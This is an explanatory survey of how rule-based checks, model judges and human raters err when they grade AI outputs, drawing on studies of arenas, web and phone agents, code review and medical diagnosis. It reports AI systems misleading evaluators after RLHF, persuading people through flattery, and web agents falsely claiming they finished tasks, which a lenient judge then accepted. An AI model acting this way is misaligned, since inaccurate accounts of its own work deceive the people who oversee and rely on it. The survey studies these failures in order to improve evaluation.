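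The rise after training is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

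The critics did not repeat the human part of the experiment. Their criticism concerns how the model became persuasive, so it doesn't change how often the evaluators accepted the wrong answers they saw. Even before training, the evaluators accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers on the reading task and 30% of the wrong programs, although they were paid more for correct verdicts.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments in which people discussed hard questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants didn't learn the correct answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation,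 they trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%.

A rater who can't solve a problem is in much the same position as these participants, although the participants were taking advice rather than marking outputs, and the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success, which suggests that evaluators should be careful about letting raters talk to the system they are marking.

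Length can persuade people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answer with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Unlike the two studies of length effects on model judges, this one varied length deliberately.

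### Style in public votes

In an arena, people submit a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated the strength of each model with a Bradley–Terry model, which they extended to include style:

*P*(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + Σ *γ*ₖ*d*ₖ)

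Here *d*ₖ is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as the amount of bold text, *γ*ₖ is that feature's association with winning, and σ turns the total into a probability.

With other formatting held constant, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, or a win rate of about 54% instead of 50%. After the researchers also controlled for length and language, the increase fell to 11.0%, or a win rate of about 53%. More varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds.

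When models are close, small effects on individual votes can change their ranking a lot. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with other benchmarks and found no evidence that it measures capability better than the unadjusted one. Length and headings can make an answer more useful, so adjusting for style may also remove some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

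A more basic objection to calling these effects errors is that users' preferences define the right verdict when the evaluation is meant to measure which answer they prefer. Someone who chooses an answer because its bold text makes it easy to scan does prefer that answer, so a judge that ignores the formatting is mistaken.

I think this objection is right for preference but not for everything arenas are used to measure. A vote can still misrepresent users' preferences if the voters differ from the product's users, or if someone clicks the wrong button. Preferences can also depend on false beliefs. A person who chooses a medical answer because it seems accurate might choose differently after learning it is wrong. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to measure what people prefer on first reading or what they would prefer if they knew the facts.

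In GDPval, experts could consider style as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and stood out for the look of its documents, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Experts were right to consider layout because it matters to real clients, but someone who only wants to know which model calculates correctly should ask them about that separately. Experts may also have recognized models by their style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

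### What improves human verdicts

Expertise helps when raters could not recognise a mistake without it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that 300 non-experts could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and that they judged the AI answers valid even when physicians had labelled them inaccurate. There is less evidence for matching experts to cases by specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit from physicians marking cases in their own specialty, but they had to infer the specialties from the cases each physician received, so they could have missed a benefit.

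More time and better tools should also reduce mistakes, but they don't resolve disagreements over standards. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison and still often disagreed. Singh and colleagues' annotators typically took 24 to 36 minutes per case, yet one counted more than three times as many recovery turns as another. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators could run code but still accepted wrong programs because they tried only a few simple tests.

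Having several people mark each output independently reduces random mistakes. If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct the mistake if the same persuasive argument misleads all three. Independence also requires that raters don't see each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used three senior physicians under these conditions. It assessed each physician against the shared verdict of the other two, or against a fourth physician's decision if those two disagreed.

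A final label will usually agree with each rater more than the raters agree with each other, but this doesn't show that the label is more accurate. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* had a balanced F1 of 0.756 with each other, and 0.858 and 0.898 with the final labels. If a reviewer keeps every verdict the two raters share and sides with one of them on the rest, agreement will rise like this even if the reviewer picks sides by tossing a coin.

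Much of the disagreement between raters remains even when they have written criteria. HealthBench provides such criteria, and differences between them explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Adding missing context looks more promising. If it reduced the disagreement rate for incomplete or ambiguous conversations to the rate for the others, overall disagreement in the labelled set would fall from about 19% to 13%. This estimate assumes that the missing context causes the extra disagreement, which nobody has tested by adding the context.

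The experiments by Jones and colleagues also support giving raters feedback on cases with known answers. Han and colleagues did something similar by training annotators on model examples and checking all their work during the pilot. Such feedback is practical when a program, a database or a slower expert review can establish the correct verdict for some outputs. It is much harder to give for qualities such as tone, where it would only teach raters to imitate whoever wrote the answer key.

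## What happens when different graders mark the same outputs?

Error rates from separate studies are hard to compare because the studies use different outputs and often different targets. A few research teams have avoided this problem by having several kinds of grader mark the same outputs. In the largest comparisons, rule-based checks undercount systems' successes, while most model judges overcount them.

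### Strict rules and a lenient judge

A web agent is a model that operates a browser to carry out a request. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four web agents on tasks from five benchmarks. Six researchers with expertise in web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and decided whether each run had achieved its goal. For one agent's runs on one benchmark, WebArena, a second annotator also judged success and agreed with the first on 89.3% of the verdicts. The experts' labels are therefore a good but imperfect reference, and nobody measured agreement on the other runs.

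Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks and with 12 model judges. The most precise judge was GPT-4o, which received the agent's actions and reasoning and a text description of the final page. The table covers the 1,106 runs the researchers kept for testing. The reported success rates imply that about 295 of these runs succeeded, and the last two columns are calculated from that estimate.

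| Grader | Precision | Recall (sensitivity) | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 96% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 87% | 0.70 |

A pass from the rules is better evidence of success than a pass from the judge, but the rules miss almost half of the successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule failed it because the reply had to match "Acadia National Park" exactly.

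The judge often accepted an agent's account of what it had done. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that this was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

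The rules' recall varied widely between benchmarks. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, the rules passed 91.9% of the successful runs and no failed ones. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, they passed only one of the eight successful runs.

### From precision and recall to a success rate

Precision and recall together determine how far a grader overstates or understates success. Let *G* be the number of truly good outputs, *P* the number that the grader passes, and *T* the number that are both good and passed. Recall is *T*/*G* and precision is *T*/*P*, so

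recall / precision = (*T*/*G*) / (*T*/*P*) = *P*/*G* = measured success / true success

The rules report about two thirds as many successes as there really are (55.9/83.8 = 0.67), while the judge reports about 19% too many (83.1/69.8 = 1.19). The overall success rate is about 27% by the experts' labels, 18% by the rules and 32% by the judge.

This ratio depends on both the grader and how many of the outputs are good. The invented grader from the first section passes 55 of the stronger system's outputs when 60 are good, a ratio of 0.92, so it understates that system's success. It passes 25 of the weaker system's outputs when only 20 are good, a ratio of 1.25, so it overstates that system's success.

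Real graders can also treat the agents differently, as the success rates from the web study show.

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 17.5% |

The rule-based checks counted 87% as many successes as the experts did for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 52% as many for GPT-4o, so they ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher even though the experts scored GPT-4o nine points above it. Dividing every score by 0.67 would not correct the order. The model judge got the overall order right but inflated Qwen2.5-VL's score by 42% and Llama 3.3's by only 3%.

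### Newer judges can err in either direction

The GPT-4o version in that study dates from November 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so the judges' error rates are weak evidence about current models. In August 2026, Wang, Gu and colleagues published a similar comparison with newer judges, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 runs by four agents using Android phone apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

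Wang and colleagues combined five models with six judging methods to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The methods differ mainly in what the judge receives. The table shows five of the 30 judges, and its last column gives the ratio of measured to true success.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Measured / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 48 screenshots | 87.6% | 96.3% | 1.10 |
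| GPT-5-mini, up to 48 screenshots | 88.3% | 95.1% | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mostly text | 88.4% | 88.4% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-mini, final screen only | 90.5% | 61.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, all screenshots | 73.3% | 98.2% | 1.34 |

GPT-5-mini was slightly lenient with one method and about as strict as the web benchmarks' rules with another. One reason for the difference is that the last screen may not show the result. In one task, an agent created a folder and then moved to another screen, so a judge that relied on the final screenshot missed the evidence. The two methods also use different instructions. When Wang and colleagues kept the 48-screenshot method's instructions but supplied only the final screen, GPT-5-mini's recall was 82.1%.

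The text-based Gemini judge's count of successes was almost exactly right, although 12.3% of its verdicts were wrong, because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancelled out. An evaluator who checked only the total would conclude that almost all of the verdicts were correct.

The type of error also varies with the model used as the judge. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of the five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of these 48 runs were false rejections. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false acceptances, often because the judge overlooked a condition of the task. One task required the nearest parking lot, and judges accepted a run in which the agent opened a parking lot in a map app without checking that it was the nearest.

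Rules did much better on AndroidWorld, one of the six source benchmarks, than on the web. AndroidWorld uses programs that inspect the state of the phone instead of matching the wording of an answer. On its 205 runs, these programs had a precision of 98.6%, a recall of 87.2% and an accuracy of 94.6%. The best of the 30 judges had an accuracy of 95.1%, a difference of one run, and choosing the best of 30 after seeing the results overstates its accuracy. The web rules' low recall therefore comes from how people wrote those rules, not from a limit on what programs can check.

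A judge's precision was a poor guide to how well it ranked agents. Wang and colleagues correlated measures of each judge's quality with how well it reproduced the human ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The correlation was 0.90 for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, 0.87 for balanced accuracy, and 0.00 for precision alone. Lù and colleagues had made precision their main measure because they were also interested in selecting successful runs as training data, where wrongly accepting a failed run does more damage.

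### A patch that works and a patch that gets merged

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results from SWE-bench Verified with the judgments of project maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

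Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The tests' pass rates needed no adjustment, because every human-written patch passes them.

The published gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%. The gap is 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment, which raises the merge rate to about 33% and narrows the gap to 24.2 points. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass.

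Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches and never accept unmergeable ones. If they do accept some unmergeable patches, the true share of mergeable patches is lower than the adjusted figure. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's stated margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer reviewed every patch.

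METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from models, though some may have guessed or recognised the merged ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, suggests why hiding the source matters. If a change had passed automated checks and reorganised code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents said they would be less willing to accept it without further explanation if an AI had written it, while 21 said they would be more willing.

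Some of the maintainers' objections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were that the patch did not fix the problem or broke something else. The merge rate therefore mixes disagreements where the tests missed a fault in the program's behaviour with disagreements where the patch worked but the maintainer wanted better code.

The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch in response to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

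The same benchmark looked too strict in OpenAI's audit, which found tests that reject working patches over details such as a function's name. Both findings can be true, because the tests can be too strict as a measure of working code and too lenient as a measure of whether a patch is mergeable. When METR had maintainers check patches that had failed the tests, it found a valid one for only one of 27 tasks. But METR did not choose those tasks at random, and a patch that the tests wrongly reject may still have other faults that a maintainer would object to.

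A maintainer's decision to merge code is a poor reference for some targets. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine of them brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. If the target is speed, the results of a timing program should take precedence over the maintainer's decision.

Some developers have tried to write maintainers' standards into an automated grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that combines tests, limits on the size of a change, and model judges with rubrics written by maintainers. One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same,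 so an ordinary test would pass the patch, but FrontierCode fails it because the warning would split in two if someone later changed where the function sends its text. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with a score of 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check how closely its grader matches maintainers' decisions.

### A jury of models and panels of doctors

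The strongest evidence for model judges comes from medicine. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used 300 cases from South African public hospitals. For each case, a panel of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis. The panels then scored 330 other diagnoses, 300 by AI models and 30 by the treating doctors. They used a scale of 1 to 5 to score the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and patient safety.

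A jury of three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses, using the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as a reference, and their scores were averaged. Second panels of doctors re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses with the same information as the jury, to measure how well doctors agree with each other.

The jury was stricter than the first panels by 0.9 to 1.3 points on average, but it ranked the diagnoses similarly. Its rank correlation with the first panels was 0.68 for the main diagnosis and 0.52 for safety, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 for the second panels. These last two estimates are very imprecise because they are based on 30 cases.

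Since the jury was consistently strict, Rouillard and colleagues could calibrate it. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion from the jury's scores to the panels' scores that never reverses their order. They fitted it on four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. Calibration removed the average difference between the jury's and the panels' scores and reduced the typical error for the main diagnosis from 1.4 points to 1.0. The calibrated jury also ranked eight AI systems much as the panels did. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which compares the order of every pair of systems, rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

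Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel rated a diagnosis as dangerous, with a safety score of 1 or 2, and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error for 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses (about four of 95) and the second panels for 16.7% (probably two of 12). With so few errors, one case more or less would change the comparison considerably.

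The jury's three models also tended to make the same mistakes. Of the eight severe errors made by at least one model, five were made by at least two, so averaging their scores gave little protection. Some of the errors counted against the jury were not its fault. In one case, the panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, the panel thought the patient's age made the treatment riskier, but the jury had not been given the age.

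Unlike the eight models in the earlier medical study, these three showed no clear preference for their own answers or those of other models from the same company. This may be because they had the specialists' diagnosis as a reference and so had less need to rely on their own medical judgment. The reference also limits the result, since the study shows that models can compare a diagnosis with one specialists have already made, but gives much less evidence of how well they would judge a case no specialist had reviewed.

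Rouillard and colleagues report that the calibrated jury matched or outperformed the second panels on every measure. That comparison favours the jury, since the researchers adjusted its scores to fit the first panels but left the second panels' scores unadjusted. The jury's rank correlations were already better before calibration, so that result does not depend on the adjustment. All the cases came from one country's public hospitals, and a jury that is one point too strict there may be more or less strict elsewhere.

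## Which verdict should outrank which?

On the web tasks, the rules undercounted the agents' successes and the GPT-4o judge overcounted them. Those researchers had expert labels for every run, but evaluators without such labels need a principle for deciding which grader to trust. Some developers put rules above model judges, many put people above both, and some researchers rank graders by how directly they check the target.

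### Rules above judges

Anthropic recommends using rule-based checks where possible, model judges where necessary, and human graders sparingly, for extra validation. Its developer documentation similarly advises choosing the fastest, most reliable and most scalable method, and lists code first. Speed and scale are good reasons to run a grader first, but they don't make its verdict more likely to be right.

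A better argument is that nothing an AI system writes can persuade a fixed program. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) makes this case for systems that repeatedly revise themselves to raise their score. A model judge tends to make consistent mistakes, so a system that keeps whatever scores well will drift toward what the judge overrates. The argument is weaker for a single evaluation of a system that was never trained or tuned against the judge.

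A program can still give the wrong verdict because of mundane faults in the grading or the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. Someone who always trusted the program would have had no reason to look for these faults. After Anthropic fixed them and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%, though Anthropic doesn't report how much of the increase came from the grading alone.

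The same Anthropic guide calls human grading the "gold standard" and uses it to calibrate model judges. This is consistent with using people last, because an evaluator can run graders in one order and trust them in another.

### People above everything

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed developers of working AI agents and found that 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. Every team interviewed in depth that used a model judge also had human review. Some of these teams had the judge score its own confidence, then sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

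Unlike a program, people can notice that a task makes no sense or that the answer key is wrong. But their authority depends on how reliable they are. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns that if human markers don't rank students' work consistently, a model's agreement with them can't support strong claims about the model's ranking.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can agree with a person even when the rubric doesn't determine which answer wins. Suppose a rubric asks for accuracy and brevity but gives no weights, and one answer is more accurate while the other is shorter. If a judge and a human rater both choose the accurate answer, they have the same priorities, but those priorities don't come from the rubric. Conversely, a program that combines scores exactly as the rubric requires can disagree with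 the intended rater if the scores it receives differ from the ones that rater would have given. The evaluator has to decide whether the target is what the rubric implies or what the intended rater would choose.

### Closeness to the target

Laboratories rank measurement methods by how closely they follow the definition of the quantity being measured. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, based on where a grader gets its standard of correctness. At the bottom, a model declares its own answer right. One level up, a program applies rules taken from the text of the problem. Above that are independent standards, such as a known correct answer, a physical measurement or the result of running code. The highest achievable levels are for properties that a formal system can settle completely. A more accurate judge doesn't move up the scale unless its standard changes.

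Yin does not count another language model's answer as independent, since it may contain the same errors. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark on Australian clinical policy. Eight AI systems gave a wrong answer to one item, and an AI model auditing the answer key agreed with them rather than with the primary source. A majority vote would have overturned a correct key. Ranking by closeness avoids this, because the item is about current policy, which the primary source sets. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

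Yin also separates showing that an answer is correct from showing that it is complete. If a model solves *x*² = 9 and answers 3, substituting 3 into the equation confirms that it is a solution but can't reveal the missing one, −3.

A verdict can still be wrong when the standard is good. Yin traces every failure in four case studies to the standard, but the answer checkers' false rejections have a different cause. The Verl checker rejects 14% of correct answers, even though its key may be correct, because it is bad at comparing answers with the key. Judging how close a method is to the target therefore means considering every step between the output and the verdict.

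### Two designs with opposite rules

Wahi's own system, PROCTOR, improves an AI agent's written instructions. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts a patch to the instructions, and a third, called the Teacher, judges the patch. Before that judgment, a program runs four checks. The first two limit the number of new examples and the number of edits. The third searches the new text for orders to read files or run commands, and the fourth confirms that the patched instructions still load and specify the same output format.

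Let *M* be 1 if a patch passes all four checks and *T* be 1 if the Teacher approves it. PROCTOR applies the patch only if

*M* × *T* = 1

The program can therefore override the Teacher's approval but not the Teacher's rejection. PROCTOR then reruns the evaluation and keeps the patch only if the pass rate on the training cases has not fallen. For some of the contract-review tasks, a model judge determines that pass rate, so PROCTOR still depends on a judge at this later step even though it ranks rules above the Teacher.

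Huang and colleagues used the opposite rule in a checker for maths answers. The Hugging Face program marks each answer first, and any answer it accepts stays accepted. A model then checks only the answers the program rejected, and can accept them. This hybrid raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98% overall. Precision was lower on Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset, where it ranged from 94.9% to 98.9% depending on the model.

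Both designs can be right, because each treats its program's verdict as final only where the program is seldom wrong. If PROCTOR allows one new example and a patch adds three, the program is right to reject it, but a patch that passes may still be bad. Wahi gives the example of an instruction that contains a specific time limit, which is legitimate if the limit comes from a professional standard but not if the optimiser inferred it from three failing test cases. No text check can tell the two cases apart, because the wording could be identical. The maths program is more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. An answer that matches the key is almost certainly right, while one that doesn't match may be correct but written differently.

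The consequences of a mistake matter too. When PROCTOR's program wrongly rejects a patch, the optimiser usually tries again, but a bad patch that gets through can damage the agent. The program seems to have wrongly rejected patches twice, when the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the program did.

Doctors have long combined tests in both ways. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls them "believe the positive", where one positive result is enough, and "believe the negative", where both tests must be positive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes HIV testing that uses the second rule. A sensitive test comes first, and only people who test positive take a more specific one, so a negative result on the first test is final, like a rejection in PROCTOR.

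If two graders have sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂ and specificities *c*₁ and *c*₂, and their errors are independent, the combinations have these properties:

| An output passes if | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either grader passes it | 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) | *c*₁*c*₂ |
| Both graders pass it | *s*₁*s*₂ | 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) |

If a checker has a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.99, and a judge has 0.90 and 0.85, then accepting an answer that either passes gives a sensitivity of 0.986 but a specificity of only 0.84. Requiring both to pass it gives a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.9985.

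Graders' errors are often correlated. One of the models in Huang and colleagues' hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accepted about 92% of all correct answers but only 59% of those the program had rejected, so answers that are hard for the program to recognise are evidently hard for this model too. The program alone accepted about 93% of correct answers. If the two graders' errors had been independent, together they would have accepted 99.4%, but they accepted 96.4%.

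Making the program's acceptances final also keeps the model from rejecting easy correct answers. Alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 72–78% of correct answers, which Huang and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to overthink simple cases. When the program checked the answers first, the two together accepted 90–98%.

### What a rejection is worth

Sensitivity is the chance that a correct answer passes. To decide whether a rejection should be final, an evaluator needs the chance that a rejected answer is correct, which also depends on how many answers are correct to begin with. If that share is *p*, Bayes' rule gives

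*P*(correct | rejected) = *p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

The Verl checker's average sensitivity was 0.86. If its specificity is 0.99 and half of all answers are correct, it wrongly rejects 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 of all answers and rejects 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.565 in total, so about 12% of rejected answers are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of correct answers and adds the chance that a passed answer is correct.

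| Share of all answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are correct | Passed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 82% |
| 20% | 3% | 96% |
| 50% | 12% | 98.9% |
| 80% | 36% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 73% | 99.9% |

Rejections become less reliable as models improve. Once a model gets more than about 88% of the answers right, most of the answers this checker rejects are right. The assumed specificity hardly affects this result. For a model that is right 80% of the time, lowering the specificity from 0.99 to 0.96 raises the share of rejected answers that are right from 36% to 37%.

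The table assumes that sensitivity stays the same, although it tends to fall as problems get harder and models get stronger. The Verl checker's sensitivity on Skywork-OR1 is 0.78. At that level, if the model is right 80% of the time, 47% of the answers the checker rejects are correct.

Huang and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the formula. They report the precision of a grader that guesses at random on the answers the Hugging Face program rejected. That precision is about equal to the share of those answers that are correct, so roughly 17% of the rejected answers were correct, with a range of 7% to 24% across the four datasets. For a program with a sensitivity of 0.93, the formula gives 17% when about three quarters of all answers are correct, which is plausible for the model they used.

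Medical students learn a shortcut for such cases: a positive result from a very specific test rules a disease in, and a negative result from a very sensitive test rules it out. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* argues that this shortcut misleads anyone who ignores how common the disease is. Similarly, the checker in the top row of the table is very specific, but when only 5% of answers are correct, nearly one in five of those it passes is wrong. "A pass is final" is therefore a poor rule for a weak model on a very hard benchmark.

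### Fixing the order in advance

An evaluator who ranks the methods before seeing results can't choose the most convenient number afterwards. In the study of web agents, the model judge gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate 12 points higher than the rule-based checks did. Without a fixed ranking, a developer could report the judge's figure for its own model and the rule-based figure for a competitor's. A fixed ranking also lets an automated system such as PROCTOR run without a person settling every conflict between verdicts.

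A single ranking of the three kinds of grader treats all rule-based checks as equally reliable, but the programs that inspected Android phones missed far fewer successes than the rules for web tasks did. It also leaves no room for trusting a maths checker's passes more than its rejections. And it ignores what is being measured, so test suites would outrank maintainers even when the question is whether maintainers would merge the patch.

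An evaluator can commit in advance without ranking graders by kind, by writing a rule that names the target, the grader, and which of that grader's verdicts are final. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of whether AI systems use the evidence they find online, comes close to this. A program decides mechanical questions, such as whether a quotation appears word for word on the archived page. A model marks the rest, but only for kinds of case where it has matched human labels at least 90% of the time and no person has contradicted a pass it gave.

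The study also treats the model's two verdicts differently. A person reads every citation the model marks as unfaithful before it counts against a system. For passes, a person re-grades a random 10% without seeing the model's verdict, until 300 have held up. This guards against wrong fails better than wrong passes, which suits a study whose main claims are about systems' failures. It also took a lot of work, since the researchers graded 4,108 answers by hand.

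### Who decides what a program can check?

"Use a program where possible" assumes that someone knows which criteria a program can check. A benchmark's designers can go through its criteria one by one, but an AI agent in a bank or hospital may have to follow thousands of rules written by other people. Developers might want a model to pick out the rules that a program can check, and Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Not Self-Decidable*.

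A program can check whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months by comparing dates, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment. Some criteria require both. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can check the deadline but not whether a conflict is material. A program that looked for any mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed.

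Rhodes collected about 22,000 labels for 832 criteria from Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 criteria drawn from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance, kappa was only 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these criteria as checkable by a program, while Llama labeled 145 that way.

On 73 rules for a working credit agent, all four models judged too often that a program could check a rule. GPT-4o had been the most cautious on the regulations, where it wrongly called only 1% of the judgment criteria checkable, but on the agent's rules that figure was 71%. Rhodes thinks these rules look mechanical because they name database fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. But the agent fills in that field itself, so a program that reads it checks only the agent's own claim.

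More detailed instructions made the models agree more without making them reliable. On the 71 regulatory criteria where the new instructions turned disagreement into unanimity, the unanimous answer was right 57.7% of the time, while always answering "a program can check it" would have been right 74.6% of the time. Accepting only criteria that all four models labeled checkable gave 97% precision on the regulations but found only 21% of the checkable criteria. On the agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, precision was 83%.

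The exact error rates are uncertain because another model assigned the reference labels for the regulations, and the agent's rules included only 24 judgment criteria. Rhodes counted 20 of these as judgment although the company had marked them for both kinds of grading. But the disagreement between models doesn't depend on these labels, and it was similar on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted. The four models are also dated, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added assigned criteria to programs even more often, wrongly doing so for 92% of the judgment criteria in the agent's rules. Until models do better, a person should sort the criteria before the evaluation starts.

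### When each grader deserves the top place

A program should rank first when it measures the target property directly and someone has checked its verdicts on real outputs. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software, a program that inspected the application's final state agreed with human annotators on 113 of 120 tasks. A model judge agreed with them on 95, partly because it saw only a small part of the terminal window and had to infer the rest. *Reveree* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work out how compiled software functions, uses rules only for stages where the agent just has to find the evidence. A human audit of 60 of those verdicts found no errors. For stages that require understanding, it uses a model judge, which agreed with the human expert on 53 of 60 verdicts and was too strict in six of the seven disagreements.

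When a program compares an answer with a key, its verdict should outrank others only if it is a pass and a reasonable share of the answers are correct. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where their precision and recall are both high, and a hybrid elsewhere.

A model judge should outrank a program when the verdict depends on meaning that the program can't detect, such as whether "180 minutes" matches "3 hours". The judge also needs a trustworthy reference, and the evaluator must have measured the judge's errors on outputs of similar difficulty. The jury that scored South African medical diagnoses met most of these conditions because it had the specialists' diagnosis for comparison. A judge that has to solve a hard problem by itself does not meet them, however fluent its explanation is.

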